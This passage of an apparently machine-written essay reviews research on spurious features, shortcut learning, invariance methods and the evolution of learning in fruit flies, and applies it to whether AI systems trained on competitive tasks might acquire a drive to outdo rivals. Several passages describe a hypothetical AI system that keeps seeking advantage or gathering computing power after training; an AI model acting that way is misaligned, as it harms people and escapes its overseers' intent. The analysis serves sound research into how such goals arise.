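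The evidence for the role of diversity is less clear on real images. In a version of Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 improved IRM's accuracy on its worst group of images from 61% to 84%, but it also improved ERM's from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead at γ = 0 is odd, because IRM relies on differences between environments and there were none. Zhou and colleagues also report gains on photographs of celebrities and birds, but the "high diversity" condition there had no shared bias, so the gains may come from weakening the shortcut.

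*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) tests this more directly by keeping the average strength of the misleading colour in Colored MNIST constant and changing only how much it differed between two training environments. IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever the environments differed at all, and better than chance once the rates at which colour disagreed with the label were five percentage points apart. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, and came close to the 70.6% of a network trained without colour.

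They then added environments without widening the range. Colour disagreed with the label in between 10% and 30% of cases throughout:

| Training environments | IRMv1 accuracy at test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 10 | 68.4% |

The extra environments did not help, and the small decline may be noise. The experiment covers one artificial task with one misleading feature, so it doesn't test the case where several features vary in different ways, in which Rosenfeld and colleagues find that the number of environments matters.

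In another experiment, Choe and colleagues made shape, the useful feature, slightly unstable too, by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. IRMv1 gave more weight to whichever of shape and colour varied less. When both varied by ten percentage points, its test accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. As shape became less stable than colour, accuracy fell towards that of ERM, which relied on colour. A method that selects for stable features can therefore favour the misleading one if the intended one is less stable.

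### One contest behind many tasks

Suppose an AI system trains on trading, debating, board games and managing a warehouse. These tasks have different rules and require different skills, but in all of them, coming out ahead of others raises the system's reward in the same way. Adding more such tasks could not reveal that coming out ahead was the wrong thing to pursue, because they would all reward it. Real AI training may or may not reward competition this consistently.

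Relevant variation would come from tasks in which outdoing others brings no reward or reduces it. For example, several agents might share a score for their joint output, so that taking work from a colleague lowers everybody's reward. A few such tasks could be more informative than thousands of new contests. Contests that differ only in how much reward winning brings would also provide relevant variation, but a learner has to compare tasks to benefit from it. Ordinary training pools the tasks, so it still favours winning as long as winning is rewarded on average.

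The example of grass and fences suggests that the contest could remain a stable feature even when its visible parts vary. Money might help in one task and allies in another, so that neither has a constant relation to reward, while "having more influence than the others, by whatever means" helps in both. An agent able to represent this more abstract feature would find it more stable than money or allies. This is only an analogy, since the theorem concerns linear prediction from Gaussian data, and an agent also changes its own data by acting. Still, varying the means of getting ahead would be a weak safeguard if getting ahead were always rewarded.

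The theory shows that training on these tasks doesn't rule out the feature, but not that the system must adopt it and learn to compete. With *s* fixed at 1, both ERM and IRM use X₂ because it contains information about Y that X₁ lacks. In the example of Ahuja and colleagues, shape already determines the label, so rules with and without the background do equally well. A learner therefore gains by tracking whether it comes out ahead if this predicts reward better than doing the task as intended does. If doing the task well always earns full reward, a policy that ignores its rivals scores just as highly.

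In that second case, what the network learns depends on the training procedure. With gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, the network eventually stops relying on the background in simple cases like this one, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that when the background matches the shape 90% of the time, the weight on the background is still at least 9% of the weight on shape by the time their added preference for simple outputs would have reduced that ratio to 0.1%.

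## What ordinary training encodes when nothing asks for invariance

Gradient descent slowly drops a background that doesn't help the prediction, but most misleading features do help. Developers rarely use an invariance penalty when they train large models. They use empirical risk minimization (ERM) or something close to it, which doesn't reward a feature for being constant across environments. The network can still come to rely on a constant feature, but only because that feature lowers the average error or is easy to learn.

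### Failing in one country and surviving

Suppose ten countries supply equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. In nine of them the background matches the animal 95% of the time, and in the tenth only 5% of the time. The photographs are blurry, so judging by shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in every country. Over the pooled data, the background is right slightly more often than that:

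0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%

If the two cues err independently and the network has no information about which country a photograph comes from, it makes the fewest mistakes by following the background whenever the cues disagree. Shape, the only invariant feature, therefore never affects its answers, which are right 95% of the time in nine countries and 5% of the time in the tenth. If the background were right only 5% of the time in two of the ten countries, its average accuracy would fall to 77%, and the network would make fewer mistakes by following shape.

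Under ERM, how much a learner relies on a feature therefore depends on how predictive the feature is on average. Constancy across environments helps indirectly, because a feature that never fails has no bad environments to lower its average. But an AI system could still rely more on a feature that helped a lot in most training tasks than on one that helped slightly in all of them.

### Easy features can beat better ones

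How well a feature predicts the label on average doesn't determine whether a network uses it, even when the feature predicts perfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data with one easy feature and 49 hard ones. A single cut-off on the easy feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each hard feature determines the label completely, but the two classes alternate in seven bands along it, so a network needs six cut-offs to use it. They measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes.

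Small networks trained on this data reached about 95% accuracy. To see which features they relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the easy feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, while shuffling all 49 hard features made no difference. The networks could learn the hard features, since they reached 100% when the easy one was absent. Trying many learning rates and other settings did not fix the problem.

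This is a counterexample to Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb that a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Ease of learning also matters, and in this case it mattered more than consistency.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. They used a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most 90% of the time. They encoded both in the same list of 100 numbers and amplified the shortcut to make it more available. Even an ideal classifier might use the shortcut a little because the two features were correlated, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than an ideal classifier did.

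When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little, and the theory in the paper gives them none at all. For a very wide network with one non-linear layer, the theory says that the network relies more on whichever feature has the larger value of

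*a* × *μ*

where *a* is the amplification and *μ* measures predictiveness. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The weaker feature therefore comes out ahead once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The formula rests on several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, not its size.

Something similar happened with pictures. A standard image network learned from pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and it relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape was the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat. (Salience affects what agents learn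 from reinforcement too.)

Later work suggests that predictiveness and availability are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a measure of availability that is higher for features the network learns earlier, and finds that a shortcut's availability rises as it matches the label more often. More reliable features are therefore quicker to learn, which gives them some advantage.

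Researchers also have no agreed definition of "simple", as Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more*. They have used the number of pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs and the length of the shortest description. Paren's own features are strings of bits. The label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so longer strings are harder.

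In one experiment, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time and a sixth, harder feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and plainer networks usually failed to use the perfect feature when it was ten or more bits long. They still fitted the training examples almost perfectly. Unlimited fresh data helped the plainer networks but often made the transformers worse. In a milder test with only two features, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature once they had at least 80,000 examples, so the total neglect that Shah and colleagues found is not inevitable.

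Paren's transformers handled noisy features better than the plainer networks, but handled complex features worse. The comparison isn't clean, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings.

More varied data could also delay learning of the hard feature. With an 18-bit feature and a fixed amount of training, a transformer scored 76% when trained on 8,000 distinct examples but only 50% when trained on 80,000. Ten times more training on the larger set raised accuracy to 100%. If developers add surface variety without adding training time, the network may learn less of what they wanted.

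### When differing environments help by themselves

The ten-country calculation assumes that training pools all the environments. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) instead studies training in which each step uses a batch from a single environment. In the paper's model, the outcome combines a constant signal with a spurious signal whose strength ξ differs between environments. The average of ξ isn't zero, so a learner trained on pooled data encodes the constant signal plus the average spurious one.

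The learner starts with almost none of either signal. Early in training, each step multiplies the spurious part by about

1 + ηξ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Suppose that this factor is 1.6 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the other half. Pooled training in effect uses the average, 1.05, so the spurious part grows by 5% at every step. If training visits the environments one at a time, one step of each kind multiplies the spurious part by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and it shrinks. The constant signal grows in both cases.

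This works only with large steps. At a tenth of the learning rate, the factors are 1.06 and 0.95, which multiply to 1.007, so the spurious part grows again. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the constant signal if the steps are large enough, but not so large that training becomes unstable, and if the spurious signal varies enough relative to its average.

The spurious signal's strength has to vary a lot for this to work. In the simulations, both signals had an average strength of 1, and the spurious one disappeared only when its strength varied between about −4 and 6, which means it had to reverse direction strongly. If a spurious signal varies in strength but always points the same way, every factor is above 1 and the signal grows. So this mechanism would not remove a tendency to compete from a system whose tasks all reward winning, even if some reward it much more than others.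 The theorem also covers only a simple model, equivalent to an unusual kind of two-layer network, and the common practice of shuffling all sources into every batch is closer to the pooled version.

However, high learning rates can help without separate environments. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with an easy misleading feature and a harder reliable one. One dataset was a version of Colored MNIST in which colour contradicted the digit in 2.5% of the training examples. Across datasets and types of network, higher learning rates improved accuracy on test data without the misleading correlation, up to the point where training began to break down. On ordinary photographs, networks trained at high rates also relied less on the background.

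In their explanation, the network learns the easy feature first, so for a while it gets typical examples right and exceptions wrong. Large steps quickly make its answers more confident. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, greater confidence makes the error on right answers shrink toward zero while the error on wrong answers keeps growing. If there are two classes, 2.5% of the examples are exceptions and the network gives its preferred answer a probability of 73%, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total error. At 99.3%, they account for 95%, and the next steps mostly push the network away from the easy feature.

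In the experiments, the peak share of the error that came from exceptions during training strongly predicted accuracy on the unbiased test. Barsbey and colleagues don't regard this as a complete explanation, but if it is roughly right, a high learning rate can't counter a misleading feature that has no exceptions in the training data.

### Networks contain features they do not use

In these experiments, a network's answers show which features it used, but not which others it encoded. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy was 73.8% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that a network classified least accurately. When the same network was tested on the birds against plain grey, its worst-group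 accuracy was 93.7%. When the background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.

The networks had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which probably taught them much of what they needed to recognise birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results from networks trained from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, such as an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. Yet a simple classifier applied to their internal features could usually identify the bottom half accurately.

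The exception was cars and trucks paired with a digit that always matched the vehicle. Shah and colleagues had used almost the same images and found that networks relied on the digit alone, although one network could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy without a digit. When the digit didn't match the vehicle in 1% of the training examples, the vehicle became almost fully recoverable from the network's internal features.

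Kirichenko and colleagues then kept each trained network but replaced its last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer. They fitted the new layer to a small set of examples in which every group was equally common, so the misleading feature no longer predicted the label.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
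| Land bird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% and 92.9% | 98.1% and 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% and 88.3% | 95.3% and 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% and 74.7% | 82.8% and 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% and 70.1% | 92.1% and 87.2% |

The benefit of last-layer retraining seems to come from the data used rather than the retraining itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) set out to explain earlier reports that the method worked even with unbalanced data. It found no improvement over ERM when the new examples had the same mix of groups as the training data, and large improvements when the mix was more even. Somebody has to supply either examples in which the correlation is weaker or a method that gives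 such examples more weight.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations, even though their worst-group accuracy can improve. Kirichenko and colleagues had mixed results with networks that classify objects more by texture than by shape. When the two cues conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture evidently lay in earlier layers.

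Ordinary training on a constant structure often "locks in" a feature in the sense that the network relies on it, though a small set of balanced examples can often undo this. The evidence that the network no longer encodes any alternative is much weaker. The clearest case is the vehicles, where the easy feature never failed in training and was far simpler than the alternative. Unfortunately, the argument about AI and competition also supposes a feature that never fails.

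Retraining the last layer doesn't erase the old feature either, so later training could bring it back into use. These networks are also all classifiers, whereas an agent's tendency to seek influence may not depend on a few weights in its last layer, and a balanced set of examples for it could be hard to assemble.

### Why a learner might keep an unstable feature

Dropping every feature that varies between environments can be a mistake. Suppose nobody recorded the weather outside the flats, but someone counted how many passers-by wore coats. Coats don't cool a room, and the habit of wearing them differs between cities. But without the coat counts, a forecast of room temperature would include no information about the weather.

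Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse this situation with a small model:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ is a cause of Y that nobody measured, C₂ is a cause that somebody did, and X is a proxy for C₁, like the coats. If C₁, C₂ and both noise terms have a variance of 1, predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and using X as well reduces it to 1.5. Ordinary regression on pooled data gives X a weight of

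*V* / (*V* + *q*)

where *V* is the variance of C₁ in the pooled data and *q* is the noise variance in X, averaged over the environments. Here the weight is 1/2. With that weight, X improves predictions in a new environment as long as its noise variance there is below 3, and makes them worse above that.

Searching for invariance can lose all of this information. If the average of C₁ differs between environments, no set of measured variables has a constant relation to Y, not even C₂ alone. Zuo and Wang saw this in bicycle hire records from Washington. They treated each of 730 days as an environment and predicted demand from four weather variables. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of variables, so it predicted the average, with an error of 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables.

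Their method fits a separate predictor for each set of variables, then learns from the training environments which set to use based on the averages, spreads and correlations of the inputs. It doesn't require any outcomes from the new environment. This lowered the error on the bicycle data to 33.8, although a more flexible method that adjusted every weight to the day did better, at 30.4. On census data, with US states as environments, their method improved on ordinary regression by less than half a percent.

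The method can learn when to drop a proxy only if the proxy fails in some training environments and the failure is detectable from the inputs. But extra variation in C₁, which makes X more informative about Y, can change the measured inputs in exactly the same way as extra noise in X, which makes X less informative. When that happens, no rule based on those inputs alone can make the right choice in both cases.

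The answer for the ten countries would also change if road signs in the photographs showed which country they were taken in. A network could then follow the background in nine countries, do the opposite in the tenth, and be right 95% of the time in all of them. ERM favours this rule because it has the lowest average error, even though the rule depends entirely on an unstable feature. An AI system that can tell its training tasks apart could likewise learn to compete in some and cooperate in others, without acquiring a general drive to do either.

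## What gets fixed in advance and what is left to be learned on the spot

A system that competes in some tasks and cooperates in others has to find out which kind of task it is in, but one that has encountered only one kind can skip that step and do the same thing every time.

Animals show the same contrast on a longer timescale. Evolution can give a fruit fly an inborn preference or the ability to learn from what it tries. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, call this a division of labour between evolution and development. Training can likewise write a behaviour into a network's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards, or leave the network to work the behaviour out from what it sees in the current task. Which of these happens affects what the learner does when something that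 used to be constant changes.

### Certainty and reliability

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, explain when learning evolves by comparing the certainty of the best action with the reliability of experience. Certainty is how often the same action is best from one generation to the next, and reliability is how often an individual's own experience points to the action that is best for it. Hollis and Guillette, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, summarise the result as learning evolving only when experience is more reliable than a fixed behaviour. This comparison replaced the usual expectation among biologists that stable environments favour inborn behaviour and changing ones favour learning.

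Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on orange or on pineapple. If orange is the better choice 90% of the time and experience correctly indicates the better fruit 80% of the time, a fly with a fixed preference for orange will choose correctly more often than one that learns from experience. If the two figures are swapped, the fly that learns will choose correctly more often.

A fly gains nothing by combining the two when it has only a single experience. In the first case the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of orange. An experience that points to pineapple is four times as likely if pineapple is better, so it lowers the odds to 9 to 4, and the fly should still pick orange. In the second case the odds start at 4 to 1, but such an experience is nine times as likely if pineapple is better. The odds fall to 4 to 9, so the fly should follow its experience.

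More experience can make learning the better strategy. If the fly in the first case has two independent experiences and both point to pineapple, the odds become 16 to 9 in favor of pineapple. A fly that switches only when both experiences agree on pineapple is right 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than a fly with a fixed preference.

That gain has to outweigh the drawbacks of learning, which can be considerable. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that flies bred for better learning had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well.

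### Breeding flies that learn, and flies that don't

The experiments use quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid once they taste it. Researchers offer flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and put quinine in one. Some hours later they offer both surfaces without quinine and breed the next generation from the eggs laid on one of them. A fly that remembers which surface was bitter will lay more eggs on the other.

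Dunlap and Stephens adapted this method, varying both how often the same choice was right and how reliable the flies' experience was. According to Dunlap's dissertation, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the interaction of these two factors determined where learning had evolved after 30 generations. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, point out that some of these environments selected against learning.

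A second experiment, published in 2014, ran for 40 generations and tested which cues flies evolve to learn about. The two surfaces now differed in both colour and smell. Colour was the better guide to where the quinine was in some populations, and smell was the better guide in others, as the blog post *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) explains. Populations in which smell was more reliable evolved to learn about smells better than colours, and those in which colour was more reliable did the opposite. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) that the key variable was the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence."

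Researchers had long known of such biases in other animals. *Origins of Knowledge* recounts that rats link tastes with sickness more readily than with electric shocks, and sights and sounds with shocks more readily than with sickness. The flies showed that a history of reliable associations can produce a bias of this kind. Evolution fixed the kind of evidence they learned from, but their choice of surface still depended on experience. An AI system could similarly learn to pay close attention to who is winning without acquiring any fixed response to it.

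### Learning in a world that never changes

In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested the extreme case, in which the right choice is the same in every generation and a fixed preference should be enough. They bred some fly populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. Half of the populations in each group could first learn which surface to avoid, because the wrong one contained quinine for the first three hours. The other half never encountered quinine.

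Learning evolved anyway. By generation 46, flies from both kinds of populations that had a chance to learn changed their choices in response to quinine, while flies from the other populations did not.

The reason seems to be that the inborn preferences never became very good. At the start, flies laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations of selection for pineapple without quinine, they laid only 41–43% there. Even the pineapple populations that could learn laid just 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple when there was no bitter taste to guide them. Pineapple was the right choice in every generation, but a fly acting on its inborn preference chose it only about half the time, so learning could still improve its choices considerably. The certainty that matters in Dunlap and Stephens's comparison is therefore the success rate that a fixed behaviour can reach, which may be far below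 what the environment would allow.

Learning also sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for pineapple and slowed the evolution of one for orange. The first result resembles the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn, such as a response to a constant feature of their environment, becomes innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, found in simulations that learning can make this several orders of magnitude more likely, depending on the settings.

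The fly evidence on this point is thin, however. An insecticide accident killed 14 of the 39 populations at generation 27, and only four of those that learned about pineapple survived to the end. Mery and Kawecki also could not explain why these flies responded more strongly when the quinine was in pineapple, even though every generation of their ancestors had learned to avoid orange.

In an earlier experiment the right choice had alternated between orange and pineapple, so no fixed preference could work. The flies became better learners within two dozen generations, and Kawecki reports that the improvement carried over to a task their ancestors had never faced, learning to avoid an odour paired with violent shaking.

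Hollis and Guillette doubt that any of this explains where learning comes from. Very different kinds of insects can learn simple associations, including antlion larvae, which seemed poor candidates because they sit and wait for prey. Hollis and Guillette suggest that learning comes with having a nervous system, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when evolution overrides it. If that is right, constancy leads to a fixed response only when selection favours that response strongly enough to displace the flexible one already there.

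### Too many things to store, or too little time to learn

The comparison of certainty and reliability leaves out two practical limits, one of which is storage. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) models an animal that has *m* memory slots and meets *N* different challenges in its life. Each slot can hold either an inborn response or one that the animal learns and later forgets. The right response to each challenge stays the same from generation to generation.

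Say there are ten slots and 1,000 challenges. Ten inborn responses cover 1% of what the animal meets. But if life brings the same five challenges over and over for a long stretch, and the animal remembers its last ten encounters, then the chance that it has met the current challenge recently is

1 − (4/5)¹⁰ = 89%

So learning covers far more, even if the learned responses are somewhat worse than inborn ones. If there were only ten challenges in total, inborn responses would cover them all and learning would be pointless. Evolution may therefore leave even permanent facts about the world to be learned if there are too many to store.

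The other limit, time, works in the opposite direction. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained small neural networks to play many short games. The weights did not change during a game, so a network could learn then only by updating its internal state, a kind of short-term memory.

The simplest game has two levers. One always gives a reward of zero. The other has an average reward that differs from game to game, following a bell curve centered on −1, and its individual rewards vary around that average. A network can only learn whether the second lever is any good by pulling it, which usually gives a negative reward.

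Suppose the average payoff has a standard deviation of 2 between games, which makes the second lever better in 31% of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that one pull reveals the average exactly. That pull costs 1 on average, and the knowledge is worth about 0.40 for every pull that remains. In a game of *T* pulls, trying the lever once therefore earns

−1 + 0.40 × (*T* − 1)

compared with zero for ignoring it. This is negative for games of three pulls and positive for games of four or more. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the second lever is better in about 2% of games, and trying it doesn't pay until a game lasts about 237 pulls. Noisy payouts lengthen the time required, because one pull then reveals less.

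The trained networks behaved much as the theory predicted. Some explored and then settled on the better lever, while others always pulled the safe one, even in games where the other lever was better. The internal state of the networks that explored settled into one of two patterns, depending on which lever was better, so an observer could have identified the better lever from it. The networks that always pulled the safe lever never collected that information, and their internal state settled into the same pattern every time.

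Close to the boundary between the two regimes, the outcome depended on a network's random starting conditions. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in those conditions, with settings for which exploring was slightly better in theory. Some explored and others never chose the uncertain lever. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

In a simulation in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, the time that simulated animals spent learning could evolve to zero early on because their networks were still too poor to benefit from learning. The modellers had to impose a fixed learning period for the first 10,000 generations, after which learning persisted in a wide range of conditions.

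Lange and Sprekeler also used a maze in which a small reward stayed in the same place in every game, while a medium and a large one moved between games. Networks trained on short games repeatedly went straight to the small reward. Networks trained on longer games searched for the better rewards, and switched to the small one nearby when too little time remained to reach a better one again. Both kinds of network had stored the small reward's location, but those trained on longer games treated it as one option among several.

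### What a language model memorises and what it looks up

A language model can draw on its weights or on its context, the text it is given. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, so a model can memorise it. But it has to learn the name of a character in a new story from the story itself.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied what leads a network to memorise answers during training or to work them out from the current input. They trained transformers on short sequences of labelled handwritten characters. Each sequence ended in an unlabelled character, which the network had to label. In the basic version, each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could memorise the label, or copy it from earlier in the sequence if the same character had appeared there.

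Networks relied more on copying when characters came in clusters, appearing several times in one sequence and then not for a long while, and when there were so many characters that each was rare. Both results fit the biological models well, because clustering makes the context a more reliable guide and rarity makes memorising harder. With a few common characters and many rare ones, roughly like the words of a natural language, the same network could both copy and memorise.

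Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of this in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Their simplified model contains one predictor that memorises and one that uses the context, and it learns which to use for which inputs. Dunlap and Stephens's flies faced a similar choice. Chan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a full language model on different collections of prompts and could produce either behaviour.

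The balance can shift during training even if the data stay the same. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a similar labelling task for longer. The networks first copied labels from context, then shifted to a hybrid strategy in which they recalled the label from their weights but still depended on it appearing somewhere in the sequence. Because the labels never changed, memorising them eventually worked just as well as copying. This looks a little like the Baldwin effect, since something the network first worked out afresh each time ended up partly in its weights.

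These experiments concern labels and facts, and most used small networks, so a tendency to compete might not follow the same pattern. If it does, the longer an AI system trains on tasks where competing always helps, the less reason it would have to check whether competing helps in the task at hand.

Exceptions would have to be easy to spot. If competing is right in 99% of training tasks, a single cue that points the other way must be more than 99% reliable before it is worth following. A plain instruction such as "share the budget equally with the other team" could be that reliable, but hints about how the other agents feel probably would not be.

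### Habits and goals

A network can learn behavior that suits a constant feature of its training environments without representing that feature. The networks that always pulled the safe lever did well because the uncertain lever was usually bad, but they couldn't tell whether it was bad in a particular game. If rivals are present in every training task and taking resources early always helps, a policy can learn to take resources early without detecting rivals or wanting to beat them.

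Selection for a preference can increase the selected behaviour without producing the preference. Researchers selected fruit flies for laying eggs on aqua-coloured surfaces, and the flies evolved to lay more than twice as many eggs on aqua. This was entirely because they laid more eggs overall, as the share they laid on aqua did not go up.

A habit, in this sense, is a response that a situation triggers whatever the response achieves. A represented goal is a state of affairs that the learner keeps track of and chooses its actions to bring about. The two can look identical in training and come apart once the constant is gone. Take a policy that has always gathered resources while rivals were around:

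| Change after training | Habit of gathering | Behaviour learned from the current task | Goal of having more than rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rivals disappear | Keeps gathering | Keeps gathering only while it pays | Has nobody to beat, so may stop or look for new rivals |
| Gathering no longer works, but rivals can still be held back | Keeps trying to gather | Tries other actions, if training gave it practice in doing so | Holds the rivals back |
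| Outdoing rivals no longer earns reward | Keeps gathering | Stops after noticing | Keeps outdoing them |

The policy in the last column is the most worrying because it could find ways to gain an advantage that never came up in training. A habit is less flexible, but a system that gathers computing power out of habit could still do real damage if it had access to enough of it.

Removing the rivals is a weak test, because a policy that keeps gathering might do so out of habit or because it has the goal of owning resources, a goal that never depended on rivals. Blocking the usual method and leaving another one open is more informative, since only a policy that represents what the method was for has a reason to switch. But a policy with a goal may also fail this test if it isn't capable enough to find the alternative.

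A habit or a goal in the weights could be hard to correct through later experience. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that the main mistakes animals make after their environment changes can be inherently difficult to correct by learning. The problem is especially simple in the lever game, where a network that never pulls the second lever gets no evidence that the lever has improved. Further training could still change the weights, provided it includes cases where the old behaviour fails and the network tries something else.

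Whether a learner acquires a habit or something more general probably depends on what varied around the feature that stayed constant. If the same action worked every time, a habit is enough. If getting ahead took money in one task and allies in another, a network might learn a separate habit for each task. When there are more tasks than it can easily memorise, it benefits more from learning something general, much as an animal that faces 1,000 challenges with only ten memory slots does better by learning.

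That general thing could be a goal of getting ahead, or an ability to work out what each task rewards and do that. In the second case, the system would stop competing once competing was no longer rewarded. Surface variety therefore discourages simple habits, but it doesn't determine which of these two replaces them.

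## Whether human status drives come from constant social competition

Human status-seeking looks more like a general goal than a habit, because whatever drives it adapts to what each group admires. Someone who moves from a fishing village to a law firm soon stops trying to impress people with well-made nets and starts trying to impress them by winning cases.

One explanation for the human drive for status is that people faced rivals in every habitat. If this is right, people nearly everywhere should want status, and status should have helped them leave descendants nearly everywhere. Competition should also explain the drive better than other features that human societies share, such as dependence on help.

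### How widespread the desire is

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them. This definition excludes power, which rests on control over resources or punishments, and dominance, which rests on fear. A manager who got the job through a relative may have power over employees without their respect.

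Several of the studies reviewed suggest a strong desire for status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more prestigious job title. In a laboratory group, 88% of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank, although in people's own workplaces, clubs and teams only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. People often prefer earning more than others to having a higher income, even if everyone ends up poorer. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did.

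The cross-cultural evidence is thinner. Feeling respected predicted well-being across 123 countries, but people can enjoy respect without wanting to outrank others. In another study, people in five countries gave up money for applause, and the amount varied by country. Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research "scant", though it points towards a universal motive.

The desire for status could be universal without being inborn. High-status people get attention, influence and scarce goods in every society, so each generation could learn from experience to want status. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that present social conditions might produce the motive even if evolution played no part.

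### Status and children in 33 societies

Foragers, herders and farmers live in different climates, eat different foods and use different tools. But all of them have rivals, allies and possible mates, and all depend on food or land that other people could use. If these shared social conditions matter, higher-status people should have more descendants in all of these societies.

In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies, each relating a measure of a man's status to a measure of his reproductive success, such as his number of wives or surviving children. They left out industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine could hide the relationship. For comparison, they analysed data on male rank and mating success in other primates.

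| Group | Number of results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Gardeners with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farmers | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herders | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| All human societies | 288 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Other primates | 53 | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 |

These figures are correlations on Fisher's scale, which barely changes small correlations but stretches large ones. An effect of 0.19 is still about 0.19 as an ordinary correlation, so status predicts less than 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. The primate figure of 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, or 44% of the variation.

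The human effect is small, but natural selection can act on small advantages over thousands of generations if the traits behind them are heritable. The effect is also similar across ways of life, which supports the argument from constant competition. Von Rueden and Jaeggi expected that status might matter less among foragers, who are often more egalitarian, but found no significant difference. But the interval for foragers runs from almost nothing to a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

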